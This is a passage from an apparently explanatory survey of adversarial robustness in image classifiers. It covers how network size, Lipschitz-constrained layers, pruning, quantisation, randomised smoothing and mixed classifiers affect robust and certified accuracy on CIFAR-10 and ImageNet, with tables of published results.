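On ImageNet, the 30 robust networks in Bunzel's collection average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The ten most robust have a higher average clean accuracy of 77.94%. The collection includes large convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from all of them.

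Larger networks were also generally more robust on ImageNet under AutoAttack in a 2023 study by Singh, Croce and Hein, cited in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025). It isn't clear whether the CIFAR-10 formula applies to ImageNet. Bartoldson and colleagues trained only WideResNets, and they say vision transformers on ImageNet still need testing.

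Zimmerli and colleagues' own experiment measures something different, though it appears to show a much larger benefit from size. They tested 36 published networks, with about 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on altered ImageNet photographs. The alterations included random changes of colour and brightness, geometric masks, added objects, common corruptions such as noise, and changes of artistic style. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of images classified correctly before the alteration that the network got wrong afterwards. On average, it fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

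None of these alterations is tailored to the weaknesses of the network under test, as AutoAttack's are, and Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that they used no gradient-based attacks. A network can handle noise and masks well and still misclassify every image when an attacker can compute its gradients. A constant classifier would also get the best possible score on this measure, zero.

The larger networks also tended to have more training data, with a correlation of 0.59 between the logarithms of the two. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both together, and found a fall of 12.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters and only 0.5 points per tenfold increase in data. This fit separates the effect of size from that of the amount of data, but not from the effects of architecture, data quality or training method, which also differed between the networks.

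Those other differences are large. The SwinV2-L network, with 198 million parameters, had an attack success rate of 16.8%, while the formula based on size alone predicts 30.1%. This gap is about as large as the predicted effect of a tenfold increase in size. The DINOv2 family allows a cleaner comparison because its four networks share the same training images, but its developers trained the three smaller ones to imitate the largest. Larger versions were more robust, and the largest, with 1.14 billion parameters, had the lowest attack success rate in the study, at 10.3%. This is reasonable evidence that size helps against ordinary disturbances, but it doesn't show the same for worst-case attacks.

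### What Lipschitz layers cost

Certified accuracy avoids doubts about whether an attack was strong enough, but designing a large network with a useful certificate is difficult. The usual approach gives every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network's constant is also at most 1. Orthogonal matrices suit this approach because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. They don't move inputs further apart, and they don't reduce the margins by shrinking the differences between classes.

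Ordinary training steps don't keep a weight matrix orthogonal. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three remedies. The first adds a penalty to the loss that pushes the weights towards orthogonality, but they rarely become exactly orthogonal, so the limit on the Lipschitz constant is no longer strict. The second lets the optimiser change unrestricted parameters and converts them into suitable weights in every forward pass of training. The third changes the optimiser so that the weights stay orthogonal after each step.

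Most methods use the conversion, and the computation it requires depends on the layer. A simple fully connected layer can store its converted weights after training and then run as fast as an ordinary one. Convolutions are harder, and several methods convert their weights in terms of spatial frequencies, which requires two Fourier transforms per layer even when the network is only labelling images. Another method, SOC, approximates an orthogonal convolution with a series of convolutions that it must recompute for every input.

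*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) compares 1-Lipschitz layers by training time, memory, accuracy and certified robustness, and recommends choosing one according to the available resources. Its main result, as Prach and Lampert summarise it, is that the layers have very different memory and computing needs but quite similar robust accuracy.

A later comparison in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) shows the same pattern. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at ℓ2 radii of 36/255 and 108/255 for networks trained with additional generated images.

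| Layer | Parameters | Method when labelling an image | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 59 million | Fourier transforms | 85.7% | 76.4% | 52.2% |
| Cayley | 68 million | Fourier transforms | 86.7% | 77.7% | 54.3% |
| BRO | 68 million | Fourier transforms | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| SOC | 83 million | Series of convolutions | 86.6% | 78.2% | 54.1% |
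| SLL | 83 million | Ordinary convolutions | 85.6% | 76.8% | 53.3% |

The best and worst certified accuracies differ by only about two points at either radius. A designer who needs fast answers can therefore avoid Fourier transforms and lose little robustness.

### Certified networks with billions of parameters

Until recently, larger Lipschitz networks brought only small gains. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that the best methods tended to underfit their training data, and that adding useful capacity under a strict Lipschitz limit was harder than it looked. LipNeXt reduces the computation needed for orthogonal matrices enough to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

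Its optimiser replaces a weight matrix W with W · exp(S), where S is a small matrix that changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal (in two dimensions, it is a rotation), so each training step turns the weights slightly without stretching them.

Computing the exponential exactly would be slow. When S is small, LipNeXt uses

exp(S) ≈ I + S + S²/2,

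where I is the identity matrix. For a rotation of 2 degrees in two dimensions, this stretches every vector by about 0.2 parts per million. Such errors could add up over thousands of steps, so at the end of each pass through the training data the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

LipNeXt also has no convolutions. It combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by moving some of its internal signals one position left, right, up or down. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel that wraps around at the image edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. A shift has no parameters and takes almost no computation.

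The table shows results on CIFAR-10 without generated images. AOL and BRONet are earlier Lipschitz networks.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
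| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

Quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting on a small dataset. AOL Large still has the highest certified accuracy of these networks at a radius of 0.42, although its clean accuracy is about ten points lower.

More data helped more than a larger network did. Training with generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 42.5% to 54.5% without adding parameters. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, over seven times as many as BRONet, was also trained with generated images and reached 55.8%, only 1.3 points more. The larger network gained more in clean accuracy, which was 92.7% compared with 87.2% for BRONet.

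The benefit of size is clearer on ImageNet. The table lists training times for one pass through the training data, adjusted to a single machine with eight H100 chips. LiResNet is another earlier Lipschitz network.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per pass | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 37.6% | – |
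| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | – | 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 41.2% | 22.4% |

The billion-parameter LipNeXt trains faster than BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. LipNeXt can use low-precision arithmetic, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision. But at a radius of 0.14, the largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of BRONet trained with generated images. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so this comparison doesn't show how much it could gain from them.

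In a separate test on 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer LipNeXt in four steps, each roughly doubling its parameter count. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, by 1.6 to 2.0 points at each step, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth helped less. Going from 32 to 64 layers added 0.7 points, and going to 128 added nothing more. Extra width also usually adds less latency than extra depth.

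These methods can't yet make an ordinary vision transformer certifiable. Attention multiplies pairs of input signals, so the larger the signals, the more a small change in one can alter the output, and no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Researchers have modified attention so that it has one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

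Even with 2 billion parameters, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.0, while Cohen and colleagues certified 37% in 2019 using randomised smoothing with a 50-layer network. But LipNeXt runs once per image, whereas randomised smoothing runs its network about 100,000 times, and LipNeXt's guarantee is deterministic rather than probabilistic.

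## What pruning, quantisation and small architectures do to robustness

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of millions of parameters, more than many phones and cameras can handle. To reduce memory use or computation, a designer can remove weights from a large network (pruning), store its numbers with fewer bits (quantisation), or start with a smaller architecture.

### What each method saves

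Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, and the share removed is the network's sparsity. VGG-16, a convolutional network common in this research, has 15.3 million weights, which take up 61 megabytes at 32 bits each. At 99% sparsity, the remaining 153,000 weights take up 0.6 megabytes, plus a record of their positions that may be just as large.

If every layer loses 99% of its weights, the necessary FLOPs also fall by about 99%, but latency usually falls much less. Processors are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once. When the remaining weights are scattered through those blocks, the processor either multiplies the zeros too or spends time looking up which weights to use. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Pruning* that removing individual weights gives only a limited speed-up on regular hardware.

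Structured pruning removes whole filters and leaves an ordinary, narrower network that any processor can run quickly. Removing half the filters in every layer cuts about three quarters of the weights and operations, because each remaining filter also has half as many inputs. Structured pruning usually reduces robustness more than removing individual weights does. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) removed half the filters of an adversarially trained VGG-16, and its robust accuracy fell from 51% to 38.0%. Removing 90% of the individual weights lowered it by only 2.4 points.

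Quantising weights from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory they need to a quarter. If the activations (the network's internal signals) also have 8 bits, the processor can use faster integer arithmetic. The number of operations stays the same, so a FLOP count does not reflect this gain. In the extreme case, each weight is either +1 or −1 and takes one bit.

Small architectures with similar parameter counts can need very different amounts of computation. *Beyond ImageNet* (Zhang, Ding and Liu, 2025) lists a ConvNeXt with 2.65 million parameters that needs 221 million FLOPs per image, and a ConvMixer with 2.38 million parameters that needs 2,347 million.

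### Pruning a large network or training a small one

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, compared directly trained small networks with networks of the same size pruned from larger ones. Their method combines adversarial training with filter pruning. It keeps a second copy of the weights in which only the strongest filters are non-zero, and alternates between training the network on attacked images, with a penalty for differing from the copy, and updating the copy.

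The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under projected gradient descent. Widths are multiples of the smallest version of each design, and an 18-layer ResNet of width 16 is the standard size. For pruned networks, the table gives results for the starting width with the highest robust accuracy, which slightly favours pruning.

| Network | Final width | Trained directly | Pruned from a wider network |
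|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 1 | 11.35% / 11.35% | 97.31% / 92.16% |
| MNIST network | 4 | 98.15% / 91.38% | 98.87% / 94.77% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10.00% / 10.00% | 53.30% / 32.41% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 65.01% / 36.30% | 70.59% / 37.93% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.52% / 38.01% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% |

Two of the directly trained networks are constant classifiers. Always answering "1" gives 11.35% accuracy on MNIST, because 1,135 of its 10,000 test images are 1s. Any constant answer gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

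The smallest MNIST network has the same design as the one that collapsed in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments left open whether the network was too small to represent a robust classifier. Filter pruning produces a network of exactly this shape with 92% robust accuracy, so the network was large enough, but adversarial training from a random start failed to find suitable weights.

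Ye and colleagues tried to make direct training work using seven ways of choosing the initial weights and several optimisers, with ten runs of each combination. Only two combinations ever produced anything other than a constant classifier, each in one run out of ten, and the resulting networks were much less accurate than the pruned one. Copying initial weights from a larger network didn't help at this size either. At width 2, it worked when the weights came from a network of width 8 but failed with widths 4 and 16.

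Pruning therefore clearly beats direct training when the small network would otherwise collapse. For the larger networks in the table, the advantage in robust accuracy ranges from 3.4 points for the MNIST network of width 4 to 0.7 points for the ResNet of width 8. The researchers tested with projected gradient descent, and testing with AutoAttack could change the smaller differences. The pruned networks also benefited from the computation spent on training the larger ones. With the same computation, a designer could train the small network on many more images, the approach that worked for Bartoldson and colleagues.

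### Choosing weights by their effect on robustness

The simplest pruning rule removes the weights closest to zero. It works well for ordinary networks, but a weight with little effect on clean images can still matter under attack. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, finds that compression may lower robustness if the method does not account for attacks, but that methods that do can preserve both accuracy and robustness.

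Sehwag and colleagues let the robust loss choose the weights:

1. Train a large network adversarially, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself.
3. Run the network with only the highest-scoring weights, attack it, and adjust the scores to reduce its loss on the altered images.
4. Remove the low-scoring weights for good and train the rest adversarially.

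Selecting the highest scores has no useful gradient because each weight is either kept or left out. Step 3 therefore computes gradients as if the selection had passed every score through unchanged. This also updates the scores of weights that are currently left out, so they can be selected again.

The table gives VGG-16's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its robust accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent with ten restarts. All versions used 500,000 additional images. The unpruned network reached 82.7% clean and 51.9% robust accuracy.

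| Weights removed | HYDRA | Smallest weights removed | Sparse network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
| 95% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
| 99% | 73.2% / 41.7% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

HYDRA takes only about 1.1 times as much computation as removing the smallest weights. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 48.3% for the unpruned network and 44.8% for the one with 95% of its weights removed. Both figures were nearly four points lower than under the original attack, so pruning had not merely made the network harder to attack with the original method.

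Networks can spare fewer weights on harder tasks. On ImageNet, removing 95% of a 50-layer ResNet's weights lowered its clean accuracy from 60.2% to 47.1% and its robust accuracy, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, from 32.0% to 21.4%. The ResNet lost a third of its robust accuracy, compared with 6% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

Sparsity also harms robustness more than it harms clean accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues trained a small four-layer convolutional network from scratch with 75% of its weights missing. It kept 92% of the dense version's clean accuracy with ordinary training, but 74% of the dense version's robust accuracy with adversarial training at 8/255.

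Another experiment started from an ordinary VGG-16 with 95.0% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. It used the robust loss to choose half of the weights for removal and left the other half unchanged. The remaining network had 43.5% accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks. Choosing which weights to remove is itself a powerful form of training, since it requires a yes-or-no decision for each of 15 million weights.

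### Pruned networks under AutoAttack

Most papers on robust pruning used tests weaker than AutoAttack. Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods and found that only nine had any AutoAttack results. They then ran the 11 available implementations on the same networks and datasets and tested the pruned networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. The table shows clean and robust accuracy for four methods on an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. RADMM is Ye and colleagues' method, used here to remove single weights.

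| Method | Before pruning | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30% / 49.48% | 83.38% / 45.40% | 83.38% / 45.69% | 83.11% / 45.50% |
| FlyingBird | – | 80.69% / 46.49% | 77.42% / 46.10% | 75.40% / 42.02% |
| HYDRA | 79.28% / 46.92% | 76.74% / 43.34% | 76.16% / 42.45% | 72.21% / 38.80% |
| RADMM | 79.06% / 44.42% | 80.54% / 43.68% | 79.33% / 42.56% | 71.17% / 37.21% |

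FlyingBird has no figure before pruning because it prunes during training. HARP and FlyingBird do best at high sparsity, probably because they optimise how many weights to remove from each layer. HYDRA removes the same share from every layer. At 99% sparsity, that leaves the first layer of VGG-16 with only 17 of its 1,728 weights for its 64 filters.

Getting much of this benefit takes little computation. Removing the same fraction of weights from each layer, smallest first, gave 30.04% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity. LAMP, a simple rule for deciding how many weights to remove from each layer, raised that to 36.98%, almost as high as RADMM.

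The original papers often overstated robustness. TwinRep, one of the methods in the survey, had a published accuracy of 49.30% under projected gradient descent at 90% sparsity, but Piras and colleagues measured 42.93% under AutoAttack. When they used TwinRep to remove whole filters, also at 90% sparsity, the network reached 78.41% clean and 44.30% robust accuracy. Networks pruned this way run faster on ordinary hardware, and they can be nearly as robust as the best networks pruned by removing individual weights.

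The ranking of the three leading methods depends on the perturbation budget. Under an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, HARP was the most robust at small budgets and HYDRA at large ones. FlyingBird led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the budget that most papers report.

HARP's results at 99% sparsity may be too favourable. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reran HARP with the TRADES loss and found that robust accuracy was 49.47% at 90% sparsity and 48.29% at 95%, but fell to 42.24% at 99%. Their own method, S2AP, aims to make the selection of weights more stable, because a tiny change in the importance scores can change which weights are kept. Before each update, S2AP shifts the scores slightly in the direction that raises the robust loss, then adjusts them to lower the loss there.

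S2AP raised HARP's robust accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points on this network. But it also applied a similar technique to the weights themselves in the final training stage. That technique is known to improve robustness without any pruning, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Claims that pruning itself makes networks robust need especially careful testing. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that a network with 80% of its weights removed resisted attacks better than an ordinarily trained dense network at nearly every attack strength. Its tests used a one-step attack and projected gradient descent. Pruning may have made the gradients less useful to these attacks without making the network more robust, so AutoAttack would be a better test.

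### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. These probabilities carry more information than a label because they also show how much probability the teacher assigns to each wrong class. In robust distillation, the teacher is trained adversarially, and the student usually learns to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean version.

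PwoA, short for "pruning without adversarial examples", is a variant that avoids most of the computation in adversarial training. It prunes a robust network and then trains the remaining weights to imitate the original, without generating any adversarial images.

Piras and colleagues pruned the same robust 18-layer ResNet with PwoA and HARP. At 90% sparsity, both had about 83% clean and 45% robust accuracy. The pruned network has about 1.1 million weights at that sparsity, half as many as the MobileNet in Zhang, Ding and Liu's comparison. At 99% sparsity, PwoA still had 76.33% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy fell to 28.95%, compared with 45.50% for HARP. On VGG-16, PwoA did badly even at 90% sparsity, with 67.50% clean and 30.49% robust accuracy, while HARP reached 80.70% and 42.83%. Imitating a robust teacher on clean images, as PwoA does, can preserve robustness at moderate sparsity,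 but it isn't a dependable substitute for training against an attack.

Architectures designed for mobile devices have fewer redundant weights. Sehwag and colleagues removed 99% of the weights from several adversarially trained networks. The pruned 18-layer ResNet had 69.0% clean accuracy and 41.6% robust accuracy under projected gradient descent, but the pruned MobileNet-v2 had only 39.7% and 26.4%. When pruned with Ye and colleagues' method, MobileNet-v2 scored 10.0% on both measures, the same as a constant classifier.

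### Growing a network during training

Another approach starts with a narrow network and widens it during training. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) begins with an 18-layer ResNet whose eight blocks have a quarter of their normal internal width, and widens one block by about 15% at regular intervals. The new channels initially have no effect on the block's output, so the network keeps what it has learned.

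To choose which block to grow, GRAPE attacks a batch of images and estimates how many independent directions each block's outputs vary in. It divides that number by the block's current width and grows the block with the highest ratio. GRAPE also adds a stabilisation term to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

The table compares versions with nearly equal inference FLOPs on CIFAR-10, under 20 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255.

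| Training | Relative FLOPs | Relative parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth only | 0.996 | 0.748 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Stabilisation only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Stabilisation, blocks grown in a fixed order | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| GRAPE | 1.009 | 0.786 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

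GRAPE gains 5.2 points of robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training, but stabilisation alone provides 4.4 of those points. Growing the blocks in a fixed order adds half a point, and choosing them by their ratio adds 0.4. The last two gains are small enough to be chance variation between runs.

GRAPE's network has 21% fewer parameters but the same FLOPs, so it takes less memory and the same amount of arithmetic. Fewer parameters at equal FLOPs means that GRAPE put relatively more of the network's width into the early blocks of the ResNet, where each weight applies at more positions in the image and so needs more operations.

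The GRAPE experiments cover one architecture and one dataset, and the researchers leave testing with AutoAttack to future work. AutoAttack lowered many published pruning results by several points, so GRAPE's 56.94% isn't comparable with the figures in Piras and colleagues' benchmark.

### Why low-precision networks can look robust

Quantised networks sometimes appear robust without adversarial training. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) attacked ordinary and binary versions of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of projected gradient descent with perturbations of up to 8/255.

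| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacked from one starting point | Attacked from 20 starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% |
| Binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% |

They suspected that the attack was failing, and ran three checks on a binary ResNet. Varying the perturbation budget revealed no problem, but the other two checks did. Giving the attack more steps didn't make it more successful, as it should have if the attack were working. Images altered to fool a 32-bit network fooled the binary network more often than images made by attacking the binary network directly. That shouldn't happen, because an attacker who can compute a network's own gradients should do at least as well as one who can't.

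The cause is one that Croce and Hein also found in other defences: the scores are so large that the computed gradient rounds to zero. If an attacker multiplies all the scores by a positive number β before computing probabilities, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

β · (p − y) · J.

Here p is the list of probabilities, y is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others, and J contains the rates at which the scores change with each pixel value. If the right label's score is 40 above each of the nine others, its probability rounds to 1, so p − y is zero. With β = 0.1, the lead shrinks to 4 and the probability to 0.86, which gives a usable gradient.

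Gupta and Ajanthan tested two automatic ways of choosing β. One keeps signals the same size, on average, as they pass from the image to the scores. The other makes the gradient as sensitive as possible to changes in the image. With this correction, projected gradient descent succeeded on almost every image, so the binary networks had practically no robustness.

Rounding the activations can hide gradients in another way. With two bits, an activation between 0 and 1 can take only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A change from 0.40 to 0.45 has no effect after rounding, so the true gradient there is zero, but a change from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the rounded value from 1/3 to 2/3. The network can therefore be fragile even where its gradients are uninformative.

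*Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports a controlled comparison of two adversarially trained networks with 2-bit activations. The network using the tanh activation function was 71.03% accurate under a direct gradient attack, but only 61.57% accurate when the altered images came from another network. With ReLU6 instead, these figures were 48.90% and 59.44%. The direct attack was now the stronger one, as it should be, and the apparent gain in robustness disappeared. The paper concludes that simple quantisation makes robustness slightly worse.

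Attacks that don't use a network's gradients are another way to check its robustness. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found that SPSA, one such attack, worked better than a gradient attack on fully binary networks. Networks with only their weights quantised showed no apparent robustness in the paper's tests.

AutoAttack partly guards against both problems, but when a network's gradients are exactly zero, only Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, remains fully useful.

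Moderate quantisation does little harm. Sehwag and colleagues stored the weights of their pruned networks with 8 bits and lost less than half a percentage point of clean and robust accuracy, even at 99% sparsity. At that sparsity, pruning and quantisation together cut the memory for the weights by a factor of 400, not counting the memory needed to record the positions of the remaining weights.

### Tolerating bit errors to save energy

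Robustness can also save energy when the errors are in the weights rather than the image. A chip uses less energy at a lower voltage, but some of the bits in its memory then flip at random. If an 8-bit weight can range from −1 to 1, flipping its lowest bit changes it by less than 0.01, while flipping its highest bit changes it by about 1.

*Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to train networks to tolerate bit errors. Limiting the weights to a narrow range makes each error smaller. Training still rewards large scores, which the network can then reach only by using many weights, so no single weight matters much. The method also flips random bits during training so that the network learns to classify images correctly despite the errors.

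On CIFAR-10, tolerance to flipped bits allowed a network to use 20% less energy while losing less than one point of accuracy compared with an ordinary 8-bit network. With 4-bit weights, the energy saving rose to 30%, with a loss of 2.5 points. The tests covered both random errors and error patterns measured on real memory chips. These savings don't depend on adversarial robustness, and a network that tolerates flipped bits can still fail when an attacker slightly changes its input.

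## Buying robustness with extra computation at inference

Pruning and quantisation reduce the computation used for each input. A designer can instead use more computation to improve robustness, by running one network many times on each input or running several networks once. In randomised smoothing, as described by Cohen and colleagues, a network labels many noisy copies of an image, and the most common label becomes the answer. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines a robust network with an ordinary, more accurate one. *Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lets a robust network classify easy images without running its later layers, which reduces the average computation per image.

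The table compares these methods. A relative operations value of 1 means the same number of operations as one full run of a reference network. The reference network is the base classifier for smoothing, the robust member for mixtures, and the same design without early exits for the last two rows.

| Method | Network evaluations per image | Relative operations | Clean accuracy | Robust or certified accuracy |
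|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, prediction only, ImageNet | 100 | 100 | 65% | – |
| Smoothing with certificate, ImageNet | 100,100 | 100,100 | 67% | 49% (certified, ℓ2 radius 0.5) |
| Mixed classifier, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 1.25 | 95.19% | 69.71% (AutoAttack) |
| Mixed classifier, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 1.39 | 83.08% | 41.80% (AutoAttack) |
| Mixed classifier, ImageNet | 2 | 2.01 | 81.48% | 58.50% (AutoAttack) |
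| Early exits, ResNet-38, CIFAR-10 | part of 1 | 0.73 | 83.79% | 43.32% (gradient attack) |
| Early exits, MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | part of 1 | 0.70 | 84.91% | 46.99% (gradient attack) |

The rows use different data, perturbation budgets and tests, so they don't rank the methods by robustness. The costs span five orders of magnitude.

### Predicting with a smoothed classifier

Labelling an image with a smoothed classifier takes far less computation than certifying it. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure counts how many noisy copies of the image receive each of the two most common labels. It returns the more common label if a fair coin would produce a lead at least that large, in either direction, at most once in a thousand tries. Otherwise it abstains.

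With 100 copies and only two labels receiving votes, the leading label needs at least 67 votes for the procedure to return it. With 10,000 copies, it needs about 51.7% of the votes. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on one graphics card.

This prediction benefits from the smoothed classifier's robustness even though the procedure computes no radius. If an attacker moves the image by less than its certified radius R, the true majority label stays the same, and the procedure returns a different label with probability at most 0.001.

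An attacker can still make it abstain, by moving the image to a point where the right label has only slightly more than half the vote. For 100 copies to give a clear result almost every time, the label needs about 80% of the vote. The bound behind the certificate guarantees that share only for changes shorter than

R − 0.84σ.

At σ = 0.25, an image with a certified radius of 0.5 is safe from forced abstention only for perturbations up to 0.29. The difference matters when abstaining is as harmful as making a mistake.

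### Why a certificate takes 100,000 copies

To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to choose a label and then 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on p, the probability that the base classifier gives that label to a noisy copy. Fresh copies are necessary because the chosen label may have led the first count partly by luck, so reusing those copies would tend to overestimate p.

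Certification took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, over 700 times as long as prediction. With a 110-layer network, it took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. At those speeds, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours, and certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 64 days.

Even when all the votes agree, the certified radius cannot exceed σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table shows how this limit grows with the number of copies n for α = 0.001. The times are calculated from the speed of the ImageNet experiment.

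| Copies | Lower bound on p | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.1 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 11 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 110 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 18 minutes |

Each tenfold increase in copies adds less to the radius than the one before. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.96σ, but going from 100,000 to a million adds only 0.54σ. A radius of 5σ would require 24 million copies and more than seven hours per image.

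Votes are rarely unanimous, so most of the copies go into measuring p precisely. A radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 requires a p of at least 0.977. About 300 copies are enough to establish that if they all get the same label, but if the true p is 0.98, it takes about 28,000 to show with the same confidence that p is above 0.977. With 100,000 copies, the bound is close to the true p for most images, and the cap rarely matters at small radii.

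### Attempts to reduce the number of copies

One way to save computation is to use fewer copies where they make little difference. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) summarises an earlier method that does this. The method roughly estimates p for each image from a small sample, then calculates how much radius would be lost with each possible number of copies. The designer can then choose how much radius to give up for speed, and the certificate still comes from real votes.

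Bhardwaj and colleagues go further and replace the 100,000 votes with a prediction. They recorded the votes for a collection of CIFAR-10 images and trained a second network to predict the vote shares from the image alone. To certify a new image, they run the smoothed classifier on 100 copies to choose a label. If the second network predicts the largest share for the same label, they compute the radius as if its predicted shares came from 100,000 real votes.

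This made certification nearly 600 times faster and reduced the average certified radius by 5–10%. Ordinary certification with only 100 copies reduced the radius by more than half.

However, the result is no longer a certificate, because the second network sometimes overestimates p and the statistical bound accounts only for sampling error. If the network predicts 0.99 when the true value is 0.95, the stated radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.58, but the true value supports a radius of only 0.41. The second network also has no defences, so a small change to the image might inflate its estimate.

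The method also has to certify about 58,000 images, nearly six times the number in the CIFAR-10 test set, before it saves any time. Collecting the votes took 180–190 hours, while ordinary certification took 11.5 seconds per image.

### Combining an accurate network with a robust one

A mixed classifier needs only two network evaluations per image. Choosing which network to rely on is difficult because the classifier can't detect whether someone has altered the image. Bai and colleagues base the choice on the robust network's confidence.

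The confidence margin is the gap between a network's two highest label probabilities. In the robust networks examined, this margin was typically much larger for right answers than for wrong ones. Even on attacked images, the margin for right answers was larger than the margin for wrong answers on clean images. Ordinary networks under attack often give the wrong label a probability close to 1, so their confidence is misleading.

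The mixed classifier therefore ignores how confident the ordinary network is. It gives that network's chosen label a probability of 1 and every other label 0. If g stands for these values, h for the robust network's probabilities and w for a weight between ½ and 1, the combined score of each label is

(1 − w) · g + w · h.

When the two networks disagree, the robust one prevails if it gives its own label a probability that exceeds the probability it gives the other network's label by more than

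(1 − w) / w.

For example, if w = 0.8, this threshold is 0.25. Suppose the robust network gives a clean photograph of a cat 40% for "dog" and 30% for "cat", and the ordinary network answers "cat". The combined scores are 0.32 for "dog" and 0.44 for "cat", so the ordinary network corrects the robust network's mistake. Suppose instead that an attacked photograph of a dog makes the ordinary network answer "cat", but the robust network gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 20%. The combined scores are then 0.48 for "dog" and 0.36 for "cat", so the combined answer is correctly "dog".

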